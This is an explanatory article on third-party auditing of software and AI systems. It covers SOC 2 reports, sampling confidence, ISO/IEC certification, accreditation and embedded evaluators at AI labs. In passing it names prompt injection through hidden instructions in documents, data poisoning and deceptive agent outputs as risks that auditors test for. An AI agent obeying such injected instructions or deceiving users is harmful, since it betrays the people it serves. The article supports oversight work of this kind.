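# Third-party auditing of software and AI systems: who verifies code and behaviour

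## What an outside check of software or AI consists of

In third-party auditing, people who neither made nor bought a company's products check the company's claims about them. Claims about software and artificial intelligence range from narrow ones, such as that an app deletes messages after a week, to sweeping ones, such as that a model will not help anyone build a weapon. The auditors include accountancy firms, testing laboratories, university researchers, reporters and ordinary users, and they differ greatly in what they can see of the product.

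Outside checks of software and AI have roots in bookkeeping and civil rights work. A financial auditor sees a company's books because the company must hand them over. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, traces AI audits to the 1960s, when social scientists began testing whether employers and lenders obeyed the new civil rights laws. Like those social scientists, most AI auditors work from the outside, without the company's cooperation.

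Many people now want more formal checks. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists recent proposals: independent audits of particular uses, private bodies that certify models, a single testing organisation, government approval before release, and outside assessors working inside AI companies. The Center also warns that a badly designed scheme could protect the companies more than the public.

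### Who counts as outside

Auditors sort checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, a company examines its own work. In a second-party check, the customer examines the work or hires someone to do so. For example, a police force might have a face recognition system tested for bias before buying it. A third party is neither the maker nor the customer. Certifying bodies and government agencies are the standard examples, according to International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wording reproduced by the European Union Agency for Railways.

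Sources disagree about whether an outside firm hired by the company it examines is a third party. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, set out a convention under which it is. Their example is Facebook, which hired the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, classes hired firms as second parties and reserves "third party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, draws the same line. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call any auditor with a contract "internal", including the "independent auditors" of the EU's Digital Services Act.

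The wider sense of "third party", anyone who is neither maker nor customer, is harmless as long as nobody takes it to imply independence. Independence means having no ties of money, management or loyalty that could bias the checker's conclusion, and a third party can easily have such ties.

### Audit, evaluation, certification, investigation

ISO, as quoted by the American standards institute ANSI, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging how far the audit criteria are met. Criteria are the written requirements or claims against which the auditor judges the evidence. An evaluation does not require criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it. For example, finding that a model approves 42%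 of loan applicants under thirty is an evaluation, and an audit begins when that figure is compared with a rule.

Certification is a public statement by an outside body that a product or management system meets a standard. Its best-known form is a mark on the product. Brundage and colleagues report that 22 billion products a year receive the mark of UL, an American testing organisation. In the European Union, many manufacturers may declare their own products compliant if they have tested them and keep the paperwork, but for high-risk products a "notified body" must review the design and run tests. Notified bodies are accredited, which means an authority has formally recognised them as competent and impartial.

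An investigation starts from suspected wrongdoing and looks for the people responsible. *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (Wilhelm, 2023) shows how this differs from an audit or an inspection, using reviews of waiting times and care at American veterans' hospitals by the department's inspector general, its in-house watchdog. An audit covered waiting times and access to care at several facilities across one region. An inspection looked at care in a single facility. An investigation examined whether employees at one hospital had manipulated waiting times to meet their targets. Auditors and investigators can also refer work to each other. At the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to its Office of Inspector General's *Frequently Asked Questions and Terms*, auditors who find a possible crime refer it to investigators, who carry guns and can execute search warrants,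 and investigators who find a badly run programme refer it to auditors.

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) found that people who work on AI often use "audit", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" interchangeably, and showed why that matters. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to draw out bad outputs. An organiser looking for unforeseen harms wants a broad mix of testers who are free to test as they like, while specialists following a fixed protocol will probably be better at checking whether a particular safeguard works. A company that says it has red-teamed its model therefore tells the public little unless it also says which kind of test it ran.

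The meaning of "assurance" varies just as much. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves the word for continuing, often voluntary work that aims at improvement, because "audit" sounds retrospective and punitive. Accountants use it in a more useful sense, to mean the degree of confidence that a check entitles its readers to have, which they grade in levels.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI within larger systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Over 66% of these audits were still concepts or proposals, which partly excuses these gaps.

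### Code and behaviour

A hypothetical bank scores loan applications by computer. It says its system considers only applicants' finances, so that two people with the same income, debts and repayment record get the same score wherever they live.

Verifying code means reading a program's instructions to check that they do what they should. In an old-fashioned scoring program, a programmer wrote every rule. One line might take 40 points off an applicant's score for a missed payment in the past two years, when the bank's policy says one year. A checker who compares that line with the policy will find the error and know exactly which applicants it affects, including those no tester would have thought to invent. Verifying behaviour means running the system and recording what it does, which can catch faults a reader overlooks, such as an outdated table of interest rates or two sensible rules that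 conflict.

Now suppose the bank replaces the program with a trained model. In a very simple version the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × income + w₂ × debts + w₃ × missed payments + w₄ × repayment rate in the applicant's postcode

The programmer writes this formula, but a training procedure sets the weights, w₁ to w₄, by adjusting them until the scores fit the bank's records of who repaid. The bank's claim is true only if w₄ is zero, and the code is the same whatever value w₄ has.

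With only four weights, a checker can look up the one for the neighbourhood. A large neural network has millions or billions of weights, and usually no single one stands for the neighbourhood. The network may also infer the neighbourhood from other data, such as the branch where the applicant opened an account, even if the bank never gives it a postcode. According to an independent report published by the UK government, the complexity of such systems often prevents users and the people affected from linking a decision to its causes.

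Auditors have to run a trained model to learn most of what it does. They can still read the code to find out which data enter the model, whether a clerk can override the score, and whether the version under test is the one used for customers. Running the model shows only how it handles the inputs that somebody tried.

What a checker can find out also depends on her access. With black-box access, she can only send inputs and see outputs. Brundage and colleagues describe most current outside evaluations of AI as black-box. With white-box access, she can inspect the internals, meaning source code or a model's weights. Gray-box access lies in between and might include the model's intermediate reasoning or the raw numbers from which it computes the probability of each possible answer. White-box access to a trained model is useful even though nobody can read the weights as a set of rules. For example,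 a checker who has a chatbot's weights can train the model further to see whether its guardrails still work (Diakopoulos 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior*).

### From a claim to a reader who can act

Accountants have long had to decide what a check must contain before anyone relies on it. *The five elements*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), starts with three separate parties: one responsible for the matter, one who examines it, and at least one reader other than the responsible party. The examiner then needs a subject that can be measured consistently, suitable criteria, enough evidence and a conclusion. Checkers of AI have to add access and a method, because they can take neither for granted. An outside check therefore runs from a claim or criterion through access, a method, evidence and a conclusion to a reader in a position to act.

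An audit against a weak criterion is of little use. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only that it "thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could confirm that claim without telling the public anything useful. A criterion can also be sound but irrelevant to what people object to. Raji and colleagues recall that Clearview AI, a face recognition company, advertised itself as fully accurate across all demographic groups by a civil liberties organisation's method of testing. The objection in several courts and countries was to how Clearview had collected the images of faces.

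The biggest difference between auditing AI and auditing in other fields is access. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in areas such as finance, health and environmental protection, and found that all of them gave auditors some access to confidential information, such as by letting them enter the premises or examine the accounts. Outside auditors of AI mostly lack this access. AI developers also change their models and the software around them so often that, according to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

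*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that an external audit needs to end in a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, or its readers cannot act on it. That seems right, but people can read too much into a bare "pass". Financial auditors call this the expectations gap. The public takes a clean audit to mean there is no fraud, when the auditor's task was much narrower.

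### One bank, four checkers

The bank is invented, but *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) lists mortgages among the things that algorithmic systems have wrongly denied to people of colour. Who could check whether the bank's claim is true?

An auditor would ask for the most access: the weights, the training data, the log of past decisions, the minutes of the meeting that approved the system, and time with the staff who run it. She would also examine internal controls, the bank's procedures for catching its own errors, such as a required sign-off before new weights go live. Suppose she borrows the four-fifths rule from American hiring and requires the approval rate in every district to be at least 80% of the highest district's rate. If the system approves 60% of applicants in one district and 42% in another, the ratio is 0.70 and the system fails.

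The four-fifths rule does not test the bank's claim. Incomes may differ between the districts, so a system could fail the rule while giving people with equal finances equal scores, or pass it while lowering people's scores because of their address. The auditor can conclude only whether, within the agreed scope, that version of the system met the stated criteria over that period.

A university researcher would ask for a way to submit thousands of made-up applications in pairs that are identical except for the address, though sending these to a bank may not be lawful. If the second application in each pair scores 35 points lower on average, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, she has shown that the claim is false. From the outside, she probably cannot tell which part of the system causes the gap or whether anyone at the bank knew about it.

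A reporter would look for refused applicants and their letters, a former employee, and the email in which somebody first raised the problem. He can conclude that particular customers were refused loans and that a manager had known about the problem since March. Without data, he can rarely say how often it happened. Raji and colleagues note that, by convention, such work by journalists, academics and non-profit groups does not count as auditing, though they credit these outsiders with some of the most stunning findings of algorithmic harm.

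A crowd of customers can check a bank's offers without asking the bank for anything, by comparing the offers on their phones and recording them in a spreadsheet. Diakopoulos points out, in connection with social media feeds, that data donated by real people are closer to life than tests with simulated users. But people with a grievance are more likely to join in, so the crowd can conclude that something needs a proper look but can't reliably estimate the share of bad offers among all customers.

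None of these people can make the bank change its model. Diakopoulos's central argument, in November 2026, was that audits produce information, which other people must understand and use before anyone is held to account. Birhane and colleagues' findings support this. They collected 341 academic audit studies, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only a subset led to the accountability the auditors wanted.

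Metaxa recounts one of the earliest cases, which went better than most. American Airlines had built SABRE, a system travel agents used to book flights. Rival airlines noticed that their own flights were missing from its results and compiled the data. When the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983, American's president more or less agreed with them, saying the company had developed the system to favour American. The rivals now had both proof and an admission, but only the Board had the power to forbid the practice, which it eventually did.

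## How a formal audit works and which standards govern it

When a company buys software that will hold its customers' data, its security staff often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) designed the System and Organization Controls (SOC) family of reports. According to CAQ (2022), an association of American audit firms, financial auditors read a supplier's SOC 1 report to decide whether they can rely on the supplier's controls over figures that end up in their client's accounts. SOC 2 reports are for a wider set of readers, who need to know how a supplier protects and processes their data.

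Sellers usually share these reports only with customers and likely customers, but Mango Practice's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2026) is on the company's website. Mango sells software for billing, time tracking and file sharing to nearly 2,000 firms, most of them accounting firms. An auditor in Tampa, Florida, examined Mango's controls from 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025 and dated the opinion 26 January 2026.

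### Acceptance, scope and criteria

Only a licensed accountancy firm can issue a SOC 2 report. Before taking the job, the firm must establish that it is independent of the company (which normally chooses and pays it), that its staff understand this kind of system and that they will be able to get the evidence. The criteria must also be fit for use. According to CPA Academy, they should be objective, relevant and measurable, and the report's readers must be able to see them.

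The company then describes its system and signs an assertion, a written claim about it. Mango's chief financial officer asserted that the description was accurate and that the controls were suitably designed and operated effectively all year. The auditor tests those claims. They are narrower than what most customers want to know, which is whether their data are safe with Mango. Mango also wrote the description itself, and parts of it are promotional. For example, Mango describes its product as "a strong choice" for firms that want their billing and documents in one place.

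The company picks the system, the period and which of five categories the audit covers: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Mango picked only security. ContractPod Technologies' *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), on an AI-based product, covers security, availability and confidentiality. Neither company included processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. A customer therefore can't learn from ContractPod's report how often its AI makes mistakes.

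Amazon hosts Mango's main product and Google hosts its file-sharing service, but the auditor did not examine the controls at either company. She also did not examine what Mango's customers have to do, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. Her opinion holds only if Amazon, Google and the customers all carry out the controls they are responsible for. A careful buyer would therefore ask for Amazon's and Google's reports as well.

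The auditor assessed the controls against the AICPA's 2017 trust services criteria. The security category has 33 criteria, all written in general terms. One requires the company to authorise, test and approve changes to its software before putting them into use, and leaves the method to the company. The AICPA adds "points of focus", which suggest what a good control might cover, but Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* notes that a company need not address every one, so long as its controls materially meet the criteria. Two companies can therefore receive the same clean opinion with quite different controls, and a reader has to go through the list of controls to see which ones she is relying on.

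The AICPA published a draft revision of these criteria in late October 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), who works for a seller of compliance software, calls it the first substantive rewrite since 2017. The draft adds criteria on resilience testing and data disposal. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, lists new points of focus on AI, including model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and the management of training data. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. If points of focus stay optional, a company could still get a clean opinion without a control for each of these AI risks. The AICPA is also consulting on the separate criteria for the system description, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks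 Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026).

### Testing a control

Suppose a company like Mango has a control requiring a second engineer to approve every software change before release. The auditor first checks whether the control's design would meet the criterion if everyone followed it. She asks an engineer to take her through one recent change, from request to release, and looks at the records along the way. If the release system lets an engineer approve his own change, the design doesn't meet the criterion, and there is little point in counting how often people followed the procedure.

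If the control's design is sound, she tests its operation, meaning whether people followed it throughout the period. She can ask staff, but she must also watch them work, inspect records or repeat the control herself. For the approval control, she picks some changes from a list of all those released that year and checks that each has a recorded approval, dated before the release, from someone other than the author. A change without such an approval is a deviation.

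Automated controls require auditors to test fewer cases. If the release system blocks every change that lacks a second approval, the auditor can look at the setting, try to push an unapproved change through, and check who was able to alter the setting during the year. One successful test can stand for thousands of cases because the program applies the same rule to each of them. This doesn't work for a trained model, since a good answer to one question is weak evidence that it will answer a differently worded one well.

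### What a clean sample is worth

Say the company released 2,000 changes in the year. The auditor checks n of them and finds a proper approval every time. If the true share of unapproved changes were p, the chance of drawing one approved change would be 1 − p, and the chance of drawing n of them in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is tiny, she can rule out p and anything worse. Her confidence that the true rate is below p is therefore:

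confidence = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, she sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solves for n, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). With p at 5%, n is 58.4, so she needs 59 clean items. With p at 1%, n is 298.1, so she needs 299.

| Clean items, no deviations | Confidence that the rate is below 5% | Confidence that the rate is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 72% | 22% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% |
| 299 | over 99.9% | 95% |

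Auditors commonly sample around 25 items to test a control that operates daily. Taken alone, 25 items with no failures are weak evidence, because at 95% confidence they rule out only failure rates above about 11%. Auditors also examine the control's design and test other controls that would catch some of the same mistakes, so they can reasonably claim more confidence than the sample alone supports. However, their overall confidence is then a matter of judgement that nobody can recalculate from the report.

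Even if all 59 sampled items are clean, almost 100 of the 2,000 changes could still be unapproved, and an attacker may need only one. The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate of unapproved changes were 5% or more, fewer than one sample in twenty would come out this clean. It is not the probability that this company's rate is below 5%, which depends on what else the auditor knows about the company.

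If an auditor finds one unapproved change in a sample of 59, her confidence that fewer than 5% of all changes are unapproved falls from 95% to 80%. For 95% confidence with one deviation, she would have needed a sample of 93. If she dismisses the deviation as a fluke and draws a replacement, the formula no longer applies.

All of this assumes random sampling from a complete list, so that every change has the same chance of selection. (The formula also assumes that the list is much longer than the sample. When it isn't, the true confidence is slightly higher.) Companies can unintentionally make the sample less random or the list incomplete. A helpful manager might choose good examples for the auditor, or engineers might make emergency fixes outside the usual system, so that the riskiest changes never reach the auditor's list. A larger sample would not fix either problem. A better precaution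 is to compare the list with the release system's log before drawing the sample.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of an AI model. If a tester draws 299 questions at random from users' real questions and the model handles all of them properly, she can say with 95% confidence that it mishandles fewer than 1%. In a service that answers a million questions a day, that could still mean nearly 10,000 bad answers a day. If she wrote the questions herself, she can't use the result to calculate a failure rate for ordinary use. A failure rate for ordinary questions also doesn't measure how well the model resists an attacker who keeps trying until something works.

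### From exceptions to an opinion

Suppose 4 of the 59 sampled changes lack an approval. The auditor asks why. If all four were urgent repairs made over one weekend and a manager reviewed them on Monday, she may decide that the later review was sufficient. It is also possible that nobody ever reviewed them. In either case, she lists the four exceptions next to the test in her report, then judges whether the company still met the criterion.

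A fault is material if it could reasonably change a reader's decision. If the auditor finds no material fault, she gives an unqualified opinion, called "unmodified" in newer standards and "clean" informally. If she finds a material fault confined to one area, she gives a qualified opinion, meaning that the claims hold except for the problem she describes. If the faults are both material and pervasive, she gives an adverse opinion, meaning that the claims as a whole do not hold. If she could not get enough evidence to form an opinion, she can disclaim one. The AICPA's *Illustrative Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination* is a model report for a disclaimer.

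A company cannot earn a clean opinion by admitting a fault. According to CPA Academy, a qualified or adverse opinion should address the subject matter itself, even when the company's assertion admits the fault. A clean opinion can still come with a list of exceptions that the auditor judged immaterial, which customers will miss if they read only the opinion page.

The auditor gave Mango a clean opinion. She added the usual warnings that people make mistakes and get around controls, and that controls that worked last year may stop working. She also restricted the report to readers, such as customers, likely customers and regulators, who know enough about the service and the limits of internal controls to understand it.

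A Type 1 report covers the description and the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report, such as Mango's, also covers how the controls operated over a period, and lists the auditor's tests and their results. A young company with no track record may have to begin with Type 1, but that report is no evidence that anyone followed the controls after that date. The length of the period in a Type 2 report also matters. Automation Consultants' *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) covers six months, half as long as Mango's.

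Reports also become outdated. An AICPA notice in the Automation Consultants report allows a company to display the SOC logo for twelve months from the date of the report. Under that rule, Mango could display it until late January 2027, almost fourteen months after the last day the auditor examined. Companies often cover the gap with a "bridge letter" in which management states that nothing important has changed, but no auditor has tested that statement.

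### Attestation standards and levels of assurance

SOC 2 is a form of attestation, in which an accountant reports on something that someone else is responsible for. The AICPA's attestation standards carry the prefix AT-C, and O'Reilly's *AT-C Preface* explains how they fit together. AT-C 105 contains the concepts common to all engagements, and each kind of engagement also has its own section. Mango's auditor worked under AT-C 105 and AT-C 205.

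AT-C 205 governs examinations, which give reasonable assurance. Accountants define this as high but not absolute, and the auditor expresses it as a positive opinion that the controls operated effectively. A review, under AT-C 210, gives limited assurance. The reviewer does much less, mainly asking questions and looking for figures that don't fit, and concludes only that she is aware of no material changes the claim would need. Under AT-C 215, the accountant gives no assurance. She carries out procedures that the parties have agreed on and reports what she found, leaving readers to draw their own conclusions. A buyer who hears that "an accounting firm checked it" should ask which of these three services the firm performed.

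Neither level of assurance is a percentage. The 95% in the sampling formula applies to one control, and the auditor combines dozens of such results with other evidence. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a separate scale, AI Assurance Levels, for audits of frontier AI developers.

Accountants have disagreed about whether the company must make a written claim. EY (2018), one of the four largest accounting firms, opposed letting auditors carry out examinations without requesting one, as the international standard already allowed. The AICPA nevertheless created the direct examination in AT-C 206. The client need not measure anything or sign an assertion, but it must still accept responsibility for the subject (CPA Practice Advisor, 2020). Both kinds of examination give reasonable assurance. A direct examination may suit AI well, since a company that has never measured how often its model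 discriminates has nothing to assert. But it also lets management avoid signing a claim that could later turn out to be false.

The international standard is ISAE 3000 (Revised), issued in 2013. It covers reasonable and limited assurance on almost anything other than past financial statements, and accountants outside the United States use it for subjects such as carbon emissions and data protection. According to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026), the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board published a draft in February 2026 that would revise the American standards AT-C 105, 205 and 210, with stronger provisions on evidence and risk assessment. The board had not issued a final version as of 22 August.

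### Standards for other kinds of check

Most other formal checks follow standards from ISO and the IEC, its sister body for electrical technology. These standards come in pairs, with one setting the criteria for what is examined and the other setting the rules for the examiner. People often confuse the two. ISO/IEC 17021-1, for example, applies to certifiers, so a certifier's compliance with it is not evidence about any AI system.

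| Kind of check | Rules for the checker | Example of criteria | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | AT-C 105 and 205, or ISAE 3000 (Revised) | Trust services criteria | An opinion on a company's claims or controls |
| Certification of a management system | ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015, with ISO/IEC 42006:2025 for AI | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | A certificate for an organisation |
| Certification of a product | ISO/IEC 17065:2012 | A product standard or security profile | A certificate for a product |
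| Inspection | ISO/IEC 17020:2012 | A regulation, or expert judgement | A report on a particular item |
| Laboratory testing | ISO/IEC 17025:2017 | A test method | Results for the sample tested |
| Verification within engineering | IEEE 1012 | The system's requirements | Findings for the project |

The year after the colon identifies the edition. ISO revises its standards, so a buyer should check which edition a certificate names and whether that edition is still in force.

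A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run some part of its work, including how it assesses risks and corrects mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard for AI. To be certified, an organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, and justify leaving out any control the standard lists.

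Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certifier audits in two stages, first reviewing the organisation's documents and readiness, then checking on site whether people do what the documents describe. The organisation must resolve any major nonconformity before it can be certified. The certifier returns at least once a year, and the organisation must be recertified after three years. The certifier may not sell clients advice on building their management systems.

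The hypothetical bank from the previous section claimed that its loan model ignores where applicants live. To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the bank would have to consider the risk that the model penalises some neighbourhoods, decide what to do about it and keep records. The certifier would look at those records but would not have to run the model, and the standard sets no limit on how far scores may differ between two people with the same finances. The bank could therefore hold a valid certificate while its model marked people down for their address. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, describes 42001 as applying at the level of the organisation. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* likewise notes that 42001 targets the management system, not the behaviour of an AI agent (a model that takes actions, such as sending emails or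 making purchases).

The certificate still has some value because many failures start when nobody is in charge of a risk, and an auditor can detect that without testing the model. But a buyer who wants to know how a model behaves needs a test of the model.

ISO/IEC 42006 deals with the certifier's competence, since someone who has audited factories for twenty years may know very little about training data. According to *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from Estonia's standards body, EVS, the standard builds on 17021-1 and addresses challenges that AI raises in areas such as ethics, data quality and transparency.

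Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier evaluates a product against stated requirements and usually monitors later production. This works well for goods such as kettles, where each unit is much like the last, but a software update may create a different product.

The best-known product scheme for software security is the Common Criteria, which is also ISO/IEC 15408. The vendor writes a "security target" that lists the product's security functions, the threats they should withstand and the intended conditions of use. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against this target, and a national body issues the certificate. Many certificates carry an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7, which grades how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, from basic testing at level 1 to mathematical verification of the design at level 7. A product with a modest target can reach a high level, so the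 level does not measure how secure the product is.

Windows 2000 is the standard cautionary example. Microsoft obtained a level 4 certificate for it in October 2002, against a profile that assumed users were well managed and not hostile. The following August, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate was correct under the profile's assumptions, but most customers used the system in conditions that did not meet them.

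**Inspection and laboratories.** Inspectors working under ISO/IEC 17020 examine a particular item, such as a lift or a boiler, and may use professional judgement to decide whether it is acceptable. Laboratories working under ISO/IEC 17025 must show that their methods are valid, that their equipment is calibrated and that they know how uncertain their measurements are. These laboratory practices are good for AI testing too, but they are hard to apply because there is no standard for harmful answers comparable to the reference weights used to check scales, and two sensible people may grade the same answer differently. Even a perfect laboratory result covers only the sample tested, which for a model means one version, in one configuration, on one set of questions.

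IEEE 1012, an engineering standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, governs verification and validation while a system is being built. Verification means checking that each stage of the work meets its requirements, and validation means checking that the result does what its users need. A bank's loan program could pass verification by following its specification exactly, yet fail validation because the specification was badly written and didn't describe what the bank wanted.

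Under the 2016 edition of IEEE 1012, engineers assign each part of a system an integrity level from 1 to 4, based on how severe and how likely a failure would be. Higher levels require more checking. The standard also distinguishes three kinds of independence: technical (people other than the developers do the analysis), managerial (they answer to a different manager) and financial (somebody else controls their budget). Of all these standards, IEEE 1012 brings checkers closest to the code, but their findings go to the project and the customer, and the public may never see them.

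### Who checks the checkers

Accreditation is meant to identify competent certifiers, since anyone can issue a certificate. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, ANAB in the United States or RvA in the Netherlands, assesses a certifier, laboratory or inspection firm against the ISO standard for its type of work. Its assessors read the firm's procedures, check its staff's qualifications, review a sample of client files, and watch its auditors work at a client's site. The body reassesses the firm regularly and can suspend its accreditation. ISO/IEC 17011 sets the requirements for accreditation bodies, which also review one another under international agreements.

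Accreditation always has a scope, so a firm accredited to certify information security systems is not automatically accredited for AI. BSI, a large British certifier, is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by all three of those bodies, which a buyer can look up. Accreditation doesn't guarantee that any given BSI audit was a good one, because the bodies' assessors see only a few. They check that a firm is able to audit properly, but the reliability of each certificate still depends on the people who did the audit.

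Sensiba, an American audit firm, reports that ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba the following May. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard on what an AI auditor should know, did not appear until the summer of 2025, after the first accredited certifiers had started work. Anyone relying on one of those early certificates might want to ask about the auditors' qualifications.

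SOC 2 relies instead on the oversight of accountants. In the United States, state boards license accountants, and other accountants review each firm's work every few years. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA's Peer Review Board has issued guidance to help these reviewers spot risks in SOC 2 engagements. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about these reports for years, says that audit firms' promises of "fast and easy" work have threatened their credibility.

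More people are selling AI assurance. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counted over 524 companies in the British market in 2024, though third-party specialists were a relatively small part of it.

### Joining SOC 2 to tests of AI agents

In October 2026 the AICPA announced a partnership intended to fill the gap between controls and behaviour. Its partner is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the offering combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, a standard AIUC launched in 2025, and includes technical tests of the agents, repeated every quarter. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such audits. The offering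 is being piloted, and its full launch is expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the company must have a third party test the agent at least every three months for harmful outputs, such as deception, bias or high-risk advice. This improves on a SOC 2 report alone because the tester tries to make the agent produce harmful answers, while an auditor who looks only at controls might just confirm that the company has a procedure for reviewing them.

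Schellman describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. The company chooses which agents to put forward. AIUC staff look for gaps in its policies and safeguards and help close them. AIUC then attacks the agent with realistic scenarios to check, among other things, whether it invents facts, leaks data or obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. Finally, an audit firm examines the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard. The certificate lasts twelve months and remains valid only if the quarterly tests continue, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company whose own AI is certified.

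Zeltser's main objection is that AIUC has too many roles. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. It also accredits the auditors itself, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier has to satisfy an outside body. AIUC does both the repairs and the testing, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 would not allow a certifier to combine. Schellman stresses that it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant, but that doesn't address AIUC's own combination of roles.

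AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business keeps them honest, since they lose money when a certified agent causes losses. This argument has some merit, because an ordinary auditor bears no such direct cost when a client's system fails. But an insurer cares about harms that lead to claims under its policies, and some harms in AIUC-1's "society" area, such as helping a stranger carry out a cyberattack, may never lead to one. According to Zeltser, the safety and society areas are also where a company can satisfy some requirements with documents alone.

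The scope of an AIUC-1 certificate needs as much care as that of a SOC 2 report, because the standard does not define "AI agent" and the company decides what counts as one and which of its agents to certify. According to Sensiba, the standard changes every quarter. This helps it keep up with new attacks, but two certificates issued six months apart may rest on different requirements.

The quarterly retests are the most useful part of the scheme, provided customers get to see the results. A company that replaces the model behind its agent the day after a test can still go almost three months before anyone outside tests the new one, but that is far better than a year. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest results and for the exact agent, model version and tools that the audit covered.

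## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that wants a SOC 2 report normally chooses the auditor, decides what the audit will cover, pays the fee and decides a year later whether to rehire the firm. Each of these powers gives the auditor a reason to please the company, a conflict of interest that can do damage even if nobody takes a bribe.

Suppose the hypothetical bank asks three audit firms how they would check its loan model. Two would submit paired applications that differ only in the address. The third would read the policy documents and interview the managers. The bank can choose the least searching audit by hiring the third firm, without anyone lying. It can also leave the loan model out of the scope, or negotiate a fee so low that the auditor would lose money by testing thoroughly.

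Once work has begun, renewal matters most. Say the bank's future business is worth V to the auditor, and an adverse opinion would raise her chance of losing it by q. If she gives a false clean opinion instead, there is a chance p that somebody will find out, which would cost her L in fines and lost clients. An auditor who cared only about money would report the fault when:

p × L > q × V

With V at $200,000 and q at 50%, honesty costs her $100,000. If only one false opinion in a hundred is discovered, L has to exceed $10 million to outweigh that. Most auditors also care about doing the job properly, but some evidence suggests that the money matters. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings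 differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Familiarity can bias an auditor even when her income is safe. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings.

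Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, interviewed two critics of the idea. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects that evaluators who get a badge and a desk and go to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also distrusts Anthropic's plan to reserve the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material. Amodei says the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial.

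Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. He therefore wants auditors to talk to these people without becoming friends with them, which is hard for anyone who visits often enough to understand the work.

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, supports embedding as a good first step towards public assessments of how companies develop frontier AI. It warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

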